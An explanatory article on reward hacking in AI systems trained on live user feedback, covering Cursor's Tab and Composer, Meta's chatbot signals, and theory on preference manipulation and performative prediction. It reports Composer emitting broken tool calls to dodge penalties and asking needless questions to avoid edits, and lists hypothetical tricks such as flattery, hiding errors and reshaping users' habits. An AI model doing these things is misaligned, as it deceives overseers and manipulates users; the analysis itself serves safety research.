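# Reward hacking through the user interface: systems that learn to shape users' preferences instead of doing the task better

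## How a system learns from the people who use it

Software companies train many of their products on users' behaviour. A video site records which clips people watch to the end, and a code editor records which suggestions a programmer keeps. Engineers turn those records into a score, and a training process adjusts the system so that its later outputs score higher. Such a system is an interface-embedded learner, meaning that it acts on people through an interface and learns from their responses there. In this setting, reward hacking means that the system's score rises in a way that does not serve the job it was built to do.

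### One cycle in a code editor

Cursor, a code editor with AI features, has been called Grok Build since 30 November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Its Tab feature guesses the programmer's next edit and displays the guess in the file, and the programmer can press the Tab key to insert it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains Tab.

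Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which comes to more than 400 million requests a day across all users. On each request, the model takes in the code around the cursor and either suggests text or shows nothing. The rule it uses to choose is called the policy. In practice, the policy is the neural network itself, including its adjustable numbers (its weights). The policy is partly random, so the same code can lead to different suggestions at different times. Training relies on this randomness because it compares what happened after different choices.

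Suppose the model suggests the rest of the function. The programmer might press Tab, keep typing, or stop and read, and the editor has to reduce her response to data it can store. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an open reproduction of Cursor's loop, gives an exact rule. The system logs a press of Tab as an acceptance, and ten seconds without a press, or any other edit, as a rejection. This rule is crude, because a programmer who learns from the suggestion how to write the function and types it out herself counts as having rejected it, while one who presses Tab and deletes the lines a minute later counts as having accepted it. The recorded response is the feedback signal, and the later steps use no other information about what she did.

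Next comes the reward, a number that the engineers assign to each action of the policy. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. At 40% a suggestion earns 0.15 on average, and at 10% it loses 0.15. Other numbers would put the threshold elsewhere (with a reward of a and a penalty of b, it sits at b/(a + b)), which means that the engineers decide how pushy the editor will be when they pick the two values. Cursor's real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

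An older way to reduce bad suggestions is to filter them. According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had a small separate model in 2022 that scored each situation on 11 features and suppressed the suggestion if the score fell below 15%. Such a filter decides only whether to show a suggestion, not what it contains. Cursor's engineers instead altered the model that writes the suggestions, which lets training change far more, for better or worse.

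They do this with reinforcement learning, the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Cursor's version is a policy gradient method, which rests on this equation:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state (the programmer's code), a for the action (a suggestion, or silence), R for the reward, J for the average reward and E for an average over many requests. π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ of its logarithm gives the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. The equation multiplies this gradient by the reward, so a rejected suggestion moves the weights away from repeating it, and an accepted one moves them towards repeating it, regardless of why the programmer pressed Tab.

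The equation holds only for actions that the current policy chose. After a single update, the old data come from an outdated model, so the company has to release the new one to collect more data. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next step. Jackson and colleagues note that most other developers of language models train on fixed datasets or on the judgments of paid labellers, and release a new model every few months.

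Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, edits files and runs commands by itself. It goes through a similar loop in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the stages. Software in the editor turns users' actions into signals, and a data pipeline condenses billions of tokens (fragments of text) into rewards. The training code then changes the weights, and automatic tests check whether the new version has become worse at anything before it is released.

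To find out whether people do better with a new version, the company runs an A/B test: it gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares their responses. In the test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Because chance decides who gets which version, it is fair to credit the new version with the difference. But an A/B test is only as good as the response it compares. RLinf's recipe is to deploy the new model if its acceptance rate beats the old one's, and a model that had picked up some trick for raising acceptance would pass that test easily. (RLinf's own trial did not get that far: for want of enough live users, the team had another AI model grade the completions.)

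The cycle then repeats with a slightly different model and slightly different code, because the files the model reads now include the suggestions that programmers accepted.

### What counts as a response

A press of Tab is an implicit signal, because the programmer presses the key to get the code and the editor counts the press as a rating of the model. Explicit signals come from people who set out to give a rating. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with both kinds in training Meta's AI chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The explicit signals were hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down and written comments, and the implicit one was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of the reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, adds the mood of the user's next message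 and whether the user comes back the following day. That paper classifies even hearts as implicit, though a user who holds a finger on a message and picks a heart has plainly chosen to rate it.

Explicit signals are easier to interpret but rare. Users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to about 0.1% of messages. Implicit signals come with nearly every interaction, but they are ambiguous. A user who sends another message within ten minutes may be enjoying the conversation, or may not have gotten an answer the first time.

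Hearts are scarce, and training involves scoring many candidate replies that no user will ever see. Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a second model whose predictions of user feedback are used in place of the feedback itself. They took a million replies from the chatbot's logs, raised the share with hearts to a tenth, and trained the reward model to estimate the probability of a heart from the conversation so far and the reply. They then trained the chatbot to score well on that estimate, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Tab doesn't need a reward model, because every suggestion it displays gets feedback within seconds.

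Across ten versions of the chatbot, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in how often users gave hearts. The same researchers found that the predictor was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Both findings make sense if people give hearts mainly for warmth.

Companies want signals like these despite the noise because users produce them for free, and in large numbers, just by using the product. The signals also come from the people the product is meant to serve. Paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and Han and colleagues argue that their judgments may not match what everyday users care about. Jackson and colleagues have a similar reason for training Composer on live use, which is that a person is harder to simulate than a computer.

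There is also a commercial reason to learn from users' reactions. In Meta's data, users who left hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation between users, so getting the same people to leave more hearts might not keep them. Friendly people may be more inclined both to leave hearts and to return. Nie and colleagues were more cautious. They found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering and relied mainly on annotators' preferences. They used only two of the signals they tried, continued conversation and thumbs up, and only to select training examples.

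### Where the score and the task come apart

A code suggestion is meant, roughly, to help someone write working code with less effort. Acceptance is often a tolerable proxy for this, since programmers have little reason to accept code they can see is wrong. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes two problems with it. GitHub's engineers had tuned the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and they realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions that are easy to accept but save little work. Programmers also accepted some code only to delete it later. The engineers therefore began to count the characters that people both accept and keep. An early attempt at reinforcement learning then produced overlong completions full of comments, so they added a penalty for needless commentary.

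Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the general problem in symbols. Let r*(x, y) be the true value of output y in situation x, which nobody can observe directly, and let r̃(x, y) be the reward that training uses. The gap between them is

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

and reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards outputs that have a high r̃ while r* gets worse. The mere existence of a gap is not the trouble, as every measurement has errors. The trouble is that training amounts to a search for high reward, and a thorough search will turn up the outputs that the measurement overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

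That definition requires the true value to fall. A looser one counts any rise in reward that does not serve the task, even if nobody is worse off. It suits interfaces better, because a trick may do each user very little harm. Both definitions depend on what the intended task is, and people can disagree about that. Nie and colleagues say their goal is more engagement, meaning that more people use the chat characters and use them more. If that is the task, a character that keeps people talking by any means has done what its makers asked. But they also describe the conversations as centred on entertainment, social connection and well-being. If the task is to provide those, the same behaviour could be a hack.

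Jackson and colleagues, writing about Composer, think that live users offer some protection. In a simulation, a model that cheats just posts a higher score. People with work to do are less forgiving, and each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. The company has had such reports to deal with (at one point Composer was producing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the pipeline threw those cases away). This seems right for tricks that get in the user's way. It is much less convincing for tricks that leave the user pleased, or that she never notices, and several of the routes to a higher score are of that sort. In the code editor, a learner could raise its acceptance rate without doing better work in these ways:

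- It could alter what the editor records, by sending out one useful completion as four fragments so that the log shows four acceptances.
- It could choose the design that draws a response, such as a suggestion that pops up just as the programmer reaches for the Tab key to indent a line.
- Flattery would work too, if she is likelier to accept code that continues her badly conceived function exactly as she began it, with a comment praising the approach.
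- It could hide failures, wrapping faulty code in an error handler that discards the error message, so that the program appears to run.
- Or it could change the user, offering the same easily predicted style day after day until she writes that way herself, or presses Tab without reading.

Random variation produces the first instance, somebody presses Tab, and the update makes that kind of output more likely, so none of this requires a plan or a wish to deceive. The routes differ in when the reward arrives. The badly timed suggestion is rewarded at once, so even the simplest version of the Tab reward would reinforce it. A changed habit leads to more Tab presses weeks later, so training reinforces it directly only if the engineers credit today's suggestion with those later presses, although the habit may form anyway as a side effect. A changed habit is also the hardest to detect in the data.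 If a programmer's acceptance rate climbs over a year, we can't tell from the log alone whether the model has come to fit her taste or her taste has moved towards the model's suggestions.

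## Fitting a user's preferences and changing them

The acceptance rate can rise because the outputs fit the user better or because the user has changed, and these explanations correspond to two different quantities that training can maximise. Let u be a user's state, which is everything about her that affects how she responds, including her tastes, beliefs and habits. Let r(u, y) be the chance that a user in state u accepts output y, and let u₀ be her state when the engineers collected their data.

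Preference tuning trains a model to produce the outputs that people's recorded preferences favour, and it treats those preferences as given. Over T rounds, it looks for the policy π that maximises

J_fixed(π) = E[ r(u₀, y₀) + r(u₀, y₁) + … + r(u₀, y_{T−1}) ]

An interface-embedded learner gets its reward from whoever the user has become by each round:

J_live(π) = E[ r(u₀, y₀) + r(u₁, y₁) + … + r(u_{T−1}, y_{T−1}) ], where u_{t+1} = f(u_t, y_t)

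The function f describes how an output affects the person who sees it. The formulas differ only in the subscripts on u, but under J_live each output gets a response now and also helps determine what the user will be like when they next respond.

The live reward of any policy splits into two parts:

J_live(π) = J_fixed(π) + [ J_live(π) − J_fixed(π) ]

The first part measures how well the outputs suit the user as she was at the start. The bracketed part measures how much more (or less) she accepts because she has changed. A learner can gain on either part, but it receives only the total as its reward.

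### A writing assistant with two options

Suppose that a writing assistant can complete a sentence in two ways. It can imitate the writer's own style, and she accepts that wording 40% of the time, however often she sees it. Or it can offer stock phrases, the "it is important to note" kind. She accepts 30% of those at first, but each showing makes them more familiar and adds 5 percentage points, up to a ceiling of 80%. (The numbers are invented to keep the sums easy.)

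Over 5 rounds, imitation and stock phrases both average 2.0 acceptances (5 × 0.40 for imitation, and 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.40 + 0.45 + 0.50 for stock phrases). From the sixth round on, stock phrases are ahead. Over 20 rounds, they average 13.25 acceptances, against 8 for imitation. Of those 13.25, 6.05 come from the eleven rounds in which the acceptance rate climbs from 30% to 80%, and 7.2 come from the nine rounds at the 80% ceiling.

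If the writer's preferences had stayed the same, 20 rounds of stock phrases would have earned 20 × 0.30 = 6 acceptances, 2 fewer than imitation. Stock phrases therefore serve her original preferences worse. They lead by 5.25 acceptances only because they changed her preferences, which added 7.25.

This doesn't yet show that anything has gone wrong, since she might have come to see the merits of the phrases. But suppose that stock phrases always have a 30% chance of saying what she meant, while completions in her own style have a 40% chance, and that she accepts the latter exactly when they say what she meant. Imitating her style then gives 8 accepted completions in 20 rounds, all of them right. Stock phrases give 13.25 accepted completions, of which at most 6 are right. Acceptance has risen by two thirds, while the number of sentences that say what she meant has fallen by at least a quarter.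 This is reward hacking even on the strict definition, which requires the true value to fall.

A learner can come to favor stock phrases without looking 20 rounds ahead. One that counts only the present response would begin with imitation, because she accepts it 40% of the time and stock phrases only 30%. But training involves random variation, and if the learner happens to show her stock phrases three times, she then accepts them 45% of the time. From then on, the short-sighted learner picks them too. A long horizon gives a learner reason to give up some early acceptances in order to change her preferences, but chance can also lead it to change them.

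### The same tuning method on two logs

Preference tuning has only u₀ in its objective, but whether that makes it safe depends on when the engineers collect the log. If they try both kinds of wording on the writer at the start, she accepts 40% of the imitations and 30% of the stock phrases, so tuning picks her own style. If they collect the log after she has been shown stock phrases ten times, the rates are 40% and 80%, and the same method picks stock phrases. Tuning then fits the habit instead of the preference it's supposed to serve, and the tuned model keeps the habit going by showing her more stock phrases.

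*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the general pattern in which, over a long interaction, a system's own objectives become part of what its users want, so that it seems to be serving their wishes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a related effect, reward lock-in, in which a system that optimises a user's preferences as they stood on one date tends to keep them from changing. They add that periodic retraining may not help, because a person in the locked-in state may express the same preference again. In the writing example, a fresh log would help only if the habit faded during a break from the assistant and the engineers waited for that break before collecting the log.

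### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists met a version of this problem long before there were recommender systems. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described, and so spoil itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Ordinary theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. They replace it with a map D(θ), the distribution that results when somebody deploys the model with weights θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss (its error) on data point z, the quantity that matters after deployment is the performative risk:

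PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

The model's weights affect both the loss and the data, so a model can be good in two senses. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk (PR) of any model. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of heads at 0.5 + θ and the actual chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. If she starts at 70%, heads come up 74% of the time. She refits to 74% and gets 74.8%, and eventually settles at the stable point of 75%, where forecast and frequency agree. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although heads then come up only 77% of the time. This forecast is less accurate about the coin's bias, but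 its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

Repeatedly refitting the forecast to the data raised the coin's rate of heads from 74% to 75% without any attempt to influence it. A forecaster would have reason to raise the forecast to 83% only if she took her own influence into account.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is well behaved and the data do not shift too much when the model changes slightly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to any continuously learning algorithm whose average regret, the shortfall against the best fixed model in hindsight, shrinks to zero. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at such a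 point never contradict the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

The writing assistant has two such stable points, imitation and stock phrases, because training on a log collected under either strategy favours that same strategy. The basic version of the theory fits this case imperfectly. It assumes that D(θ) has no memory, so deploying the same model always yields the same data, whereas a writer's habits depend on everything the writer has seen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which the data change over time.

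### Learning and steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two ways of doing well. Let R(φ, θ) be the loss of model θ on the data that an earlier model φ produced. Then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [ R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ) ]

The first term is learning, which means doing well on people as they are. The bracketed term is steering, the change in loss from pushing people towards behaviour that suits the model. The equation has the same form as the split of J_live above, with loss in place of reward. Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction applies to any objective.

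What a company optimises depends on how it chooses its models. Training on historical data optimises only the learning term. Hardt and colleagues count A/B tests among the methods that optimise both terms, because a test measures what users do after they have met the new version. An A/B test is therefore not simply a neutral check. If the makers of the writing assistant test stock phrases against imitation for 5 rounds, the two tie. If they run the test for 20 rounds, which sounds more careful, stock phrases win by 13.25 to 8 and the company ships them. The winning version works by changing the writer, though nobody in the company has to intend this or even notice it.

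How much a firm can gain by steering users depends on how far it can move them. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power P as the largest average change in users' data it could cause through its choice of model. They prove that the loss of a model trained on past data is at most 4LP higher than that of the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss once users have reacted to it. Here L measures how sharply the loss reacts to changes in the data. A firm with little power over its users therefore has little reason to steer them rather than simply learn from their past data.

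They also work out what raises and lowers P in a simplified market where people adjust their own data to get a favourable decision. Personalisation raises it, because the firm can push each person as far as that person will go. Competition lowers it, and with two interchangeable firms it can drop to zero. The personalisation result seems to apply to an assistant that adapts to one writer, but the competition result applies less well. People in the model know what they give up by adjusting and will leave for a better offer, whereas a writer who has slipped into stock phrases may not know that she has lost anything.

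### Reading the incentive off a diagram

Designers can use causal influence diagrams to check, before training a system, whether it would have an incentive to steer users. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a decision problem as a set of nodes with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the system's decision, one or more are its utility (what it maximises), and the rest are facts about the world. In their example of a content recommender, arrows run from the posts the system chooses to the user's clicks and opinions, and from the user's opinions to her clicks.

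They then define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, a system has one over a variable X if controlling X is a means to higher utility. To make this exact, let U_{X_d} be the utility the system would get if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the system's actual decision stayed in place everywhere else. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

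E[ U_{X_d} ] ≠ E[ U ]

for some d, given what the system observes when it decides.

The writing assistant's choice of a 20-round policy can be treated as a single decision. The best policy shows stock phrases and gets 13.25 acceptances. If the assistant showed the same phrases but the writer had the habits she would have formed with an assistant that always imitated her, acceptances would fall to 6. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on her habits. Over 5 rounds there is none, because imitation is then also optimal and gets 2.0 acceptances whatever her habits are.

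Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. This is useful because a designer often knows which arrows exist without knowing any of the numbers. But a chain shows only that some set of numbers would create the incentive, not whether the incentive is strong or negligible. The answer may also be wrong if the designer has left out an arrow.

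J_fixed has no arrow from the user's current state to the utility, so no path to the utility runs through her habits. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user predicts, and later work on path-specific objectives develops this idea. They require the predictions to be about the original user, without the effect of the posts she has since read, which rules out a reward model fitted to the writer's later log.

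The system may still change people even when the path is cut. The definition excludes side effects by design, and the coin that drifted from 74% to 75% heads under plain refitting shows how such an effect can arise. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the user's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. A system rewarded only for acting at random could meet that definition if its outputs happened to shift people's tastes.

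### Fitting a rater, exploiting her bias, changing her

People who worry that a system is "manipulating its raters" may mean any of three things. The assistant may fit the writer's preferences. If it learns that she likes short sentences and offers them, she accepts more suggestions because the wording is better by her own standards. It may exploit a bias she already had. If she has always accepted long, confident completions without reading to the end, an assistant that learns to write them will do well with her on the first day and equally well a year later. Or it may change her preferences, as the stock phrases do.

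| | Acceptance rate | Her response to an old, saved suggestion | Share of suggestions that say what she meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the rater | Rises | Stays the same | Rises |
| Exploiting a fixed bias | Rises | Stays the same | Stays level or falls |
| Changing the rater | Rises | Changes | Could go either way |

A system that exploits a user's biases is reward hacking, even if it does not change her preferences. The fixed-user objective, J_fixed, does not prevent this, because it counts a biased response as much as a considered one. The tilt of preference data towards answers that agree with the rater is an example of such a bias. Changing the rater, however, is not always reward hacking, because some changes make her a better judge.

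The acceptance log alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) concludes that once people have used an adaptive system for a while, it becomes impossible to know whether the system is doing a good job or has changed their preferences so that it seems to be. That is too pessimistic if the system's makers can collect other data. The makers of the writing assistant could save a hundred suggestions from the first week and repeat them, unannounced, a year later. If she then accepts far more of the old stock phrases, she has changed. To find out whether the assistant changed her, they would need to compare her with similar writers who had used a different version or none. To tell a good fit from an exploited bias, they would have to ask her what she had meant, sentence by sentence, which takes much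 more work than logging a key press.

Asking users what they prefer also has problems. Ashton and Franklin cite a 2012 experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered the record of preferences that participants had just stated. Participants often changed their views to match the false record. Ashton and Franklin also stress mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often, which drives the stock phrases from 30% to 80%.

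Exploiting a user's preferences can also be hard to distinguish from changing them within a single answer. Carroll and colleagues point out that when chatbots are trained on human preferences, annotators usually compare answers after reading them. An answer that persuades an annotator of something false has changed her before she rates it, even if she never sees the system again. This can be described as exploiting a fixed weakness for persuasive prose or as changing her mind very quickly. For a company deciding what to fix, it is more useful to know whether the effect outlasts the rating, because a lasting effect will also contaminate later data.

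### Which changes are legitimate

Changing a person's preferences can be part of helping them, as it is in good teaching. Music students come to like pieces that once bored them, and a patient in therapy may stop wanting what she wanted when she arrived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that efforts to minimise manipulation could make AI systems less useful, for instance as educational tools. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes persuasion and nudging from manipulation and coercion. Ordinary language has words for this distinction, but it is hard to turn it into something a training process can use.

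Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning so that a person's reward function can change, including in response to the system's actions. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob initially rates doing nothing at +10 a step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. If the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at +100 and doing nothing at −100. The J_live objective adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. After three steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores 30. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under this objective is therefore to convert him, even though he objects at the outset.

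A defender of J_live might reply that the numbers are wrong, because if conversion is really so bad, Bob's present objection should be larger and should grow with the number of years he stands to lose. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to outweigh the objection, and so on indefinitely. Adding the ratings also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons are possible.

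Perhaps, then, some other version of the user should do the scoring. They compare eight criteria:

| Criterion | Whose ratings count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as she is at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The user as she ends up | Converts Bob even when there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | Can lock her in, or serve an ambition she has outgrown |
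| Natural shifts reward | The user as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her to become better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The present user, but only policies that leave her natural development unchanged count | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present user, one step at a time | Allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
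| Privileged reward | One version that the designers select | Somebody has to select it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become; none may do worse than with no system at all | Often permits nothing except inaction |

The failure of initial reward is the surprising one, since optimizing it seems to give a system no reason to tamper with anyone's preferences. The counterexample comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will then rate each step at −10. The system changes his preferences because fulfilling his ambition causes the change.

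ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable"), their own proposal, is the most cautious of the eight. It allows influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates the outcome at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case it correctly recommends doing nothing. But it can be too lax. Every version of the writer accepts some stock phrases, and with no assistant she would accept nothing. If acceptances are the reward, ParetoUD therefore allows both stock phrases and imitation. The strength of its guarantee depends on the ratings and on the alternative used for comparison.

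*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of change instead. Its "bounded influence" criterion caps how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. In the writing example, a cap of 10 points would work well because acceptance of stock phrases could never exceed 40%, the same as for imitation, so the assistant would gain nothing by promoting them.

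The same acceptance rates could also come from a user learning something useful. A writer who is learning English might accept 30% of the assistant's idiomatic phrases at first because they look odd to her, and 80% once she has learned what they mean and is right to accept them. The same cap would stop her learning when her acceptance rate reached 40%.

Carroll and colleagues make this point with a second example that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired, scrolling on her phone, and does not want an AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once it has, she is energetic and glad of the nudges. Many people would allow the trainer but stop the conspiracy feed. A rule that gives both verdicts must use information beyond the states, actions and ratings, because those are the same in both cases.

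For the two writers it is fairly clear what that is. The phrases express what the student means and not what the other writer means, and somebody could check this without settling whose preferences have authority. Much of what assistants do has an outside standard of this kind, such as whether the code runs or the summary matches the document. For matters of taste and conviction, which mostly lack one, a more promising guide is whether and how the person wants her own preferences to change. The student asked for the change by signing up for lessons, while Bob would have refused his. Carroll and colleagues say that their framework can express such wishes only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions rate the preference changes themselves. A system could then follow Bob's view of being converted instead of adding up his ratings of the content. But that view is also part of his state,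 so the conspiracy theories can change it too.

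## Gaming the event that the interface records

A learner can also raise its score without changing what its users want. Software records a user's reaction as an event, decides whether to keep it and turns it into a number, which is then used to update the model's weights. A policy that interferes with any of these steps can collect more reward without doing better work. Jackson and colleagues saw Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learn two such tricks while training on live users.

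### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are short structured requests that the editor carries out. Cursor's training pipeline originally discarded examples with malformed calls that the editor couldn't run. Composer learned to produce malformed calls on tasks where it would probably fail, because discarded examples couldn't receive a negative reward.

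Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that success earns +1 and failure −1, and that Composer has a 20% chance of success on some kind of task. An honest attempt then averages

0.2 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

while a broken call earns nothing, good or bad. Since each attempt moves the weights in proportion to its reward, honest attempts become less likely. The discarded examples don't move the weights at all, but the probabilities still have to add up to 1, so whatever honest attempts lose goes to broken calls. Broken calls spread without ever earning a reward, simply because training penalises the alternative.

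The shift starts slowly. If h is the probability of an honest attempt, the average change in its log-odds is proportional to −0.6 × h × (1 − h). When broken calls are accidents that happen 2% of the time, the magnitude of this expression is about 0.012. When they make up half of all attempts, it is 0.15, nearly thirteen times as large. An engineer looking at the early data could easily take the broken calls for ordinary mistakes.

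On a task with an 80% chance of success, an honest attempt averages +0.6, so the same rule makes honest attempts more common. If the network can tell the two kinds of task apart, broken calls replace honest attempts only where the chance of success is below 50%. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, and they would look deliberate from the outside, but the update rule is enough to produce them.

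Many training programs first subtract an average from each reward. If that average covers many kinds of tasks, attempts at the hard ones still come out negative and the drift continues. Comparing each attempt only with other scored attempts at the same task would stop the drift, because the adjusted rewards for each task would then sum to zero. But a live user normally sends a request only once, so there are no other attempts to compare.

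Cursor's engineers fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. A broken call that scores −1 does worse than an honest attempt that averages −0.6, so training makes honest attempts more likely again. A penalty of −0.5 would be too small, because a broken call would still score better than an honest attempt on any task with less than a 25% chance of success, including this one.

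Discarding awkward examples can be reasonable. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, leaves out answers that hit the length limit, on the grounds that a penalty would punish sound reasoning for running long. This made training steadier. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), however, found that giving cut-off answers a negative score made the model use its tokens more efficiently and did no harm in later stages. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites a team whose outputs grew too quickly when it left out the overlong ones. The arithmetic above would suggest this result, because a model can then avoid the penalty for failing by running past the limit. Cursor saw no benefit from leaving out overlong answers in small trials, so it keeps them in.

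Malformed calls can also spread for other reasons. In the training runs behind *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a model that made a malformed call received an error message and continued. An 8-billion-parameter model handled this, but a 4-billion-parameter model collapsed into malformed calls after about 40 training steps. The remedy, similar to Cursor's, was to end the attempt immediately and count it as a violation.

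### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it can't lose points for code it hasn't written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, so the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. They noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

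Cursor's Tab feature also lets the model avoid hard cases by design, since showing nothing earns a reward of 0. This is reasonable for Tab because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for anything. Composer's users make requests, so a model that avoids every hard one is not much use to them.

Yet the engineers couldn't mark every question as a failure, as they could with broken calls. They want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and a flat penalty would teach it to make edits users didn't want. If a good edit again earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, asking scores better than editing whenever the chance of a good edit is below 50%, whether the request is unclear or just difficult. A better reward would credit the question with the result of the edit that follows. If the user's answer raises the chance of a good edit from 40% to 80%, that edit averages +0.6 instead of −0.2,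 and the question was worth asking. If the answer leaves the chance at 40%, the question has only taken up the user's time, and a small penalty for delay would make asking score worse than editing right away.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes tests for both kinds of mistake. One checks how the model handles ambiguous prompts, and the other checks whether it refrains from editing when the user has only asked a question. The report also lists penalties for bad habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. Cursor's engineers watch for new habits during training and sometimes add a reward to counter one. In one case, the model wrote its long deliberations into code comments. This approach is sensible, but engineers can only counter the habits they notice.

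### How far live users can be relied on

Jackson and colleagues, who regard live users as less forgiving than a simulation, add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but the tricks appear when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

Jackson and colleagues' own two cases give the argument limited support. In one, a user whose request ended in a broken tool call had good reason to be annoyed, but her annoyance could not correct the model because the pipeline had dropped the example. Unforgiving users can correct a model only through the events that the pipeline keeps. In the other, Jackson and colleagues credit their monitoring with discovering that the model was asking more clarifying questions. A user who gets a plausible question will probably just answer it, and she can't see that the model is asking everyone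 else more questions too.

GitHub's experience with next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature much like Tab, is better evidence that users do object. In 2025, developers wrote in to complain that the feature was showing too many suggestions, and GitHub's engineers responded by making the May release suggest edits less readily. The problem had not shown up in the responses recorded during the A/B test of the April release. The model showed 17.9% more suggestions, yet developers accepted a larger share of them (up 10.0%) and hid suggestions 17.5% less often. Training a model on those responses would have reinforced April's behaviour.

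Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours in the background, so that users respond less often but judge a complete result. Agents may then find it harder to avoid making an edit, because the job would be visibly unfinished at the end. But there would also be fewer responses in which to notice a new way of gaming the feedback.

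### Farewells that earn hearts

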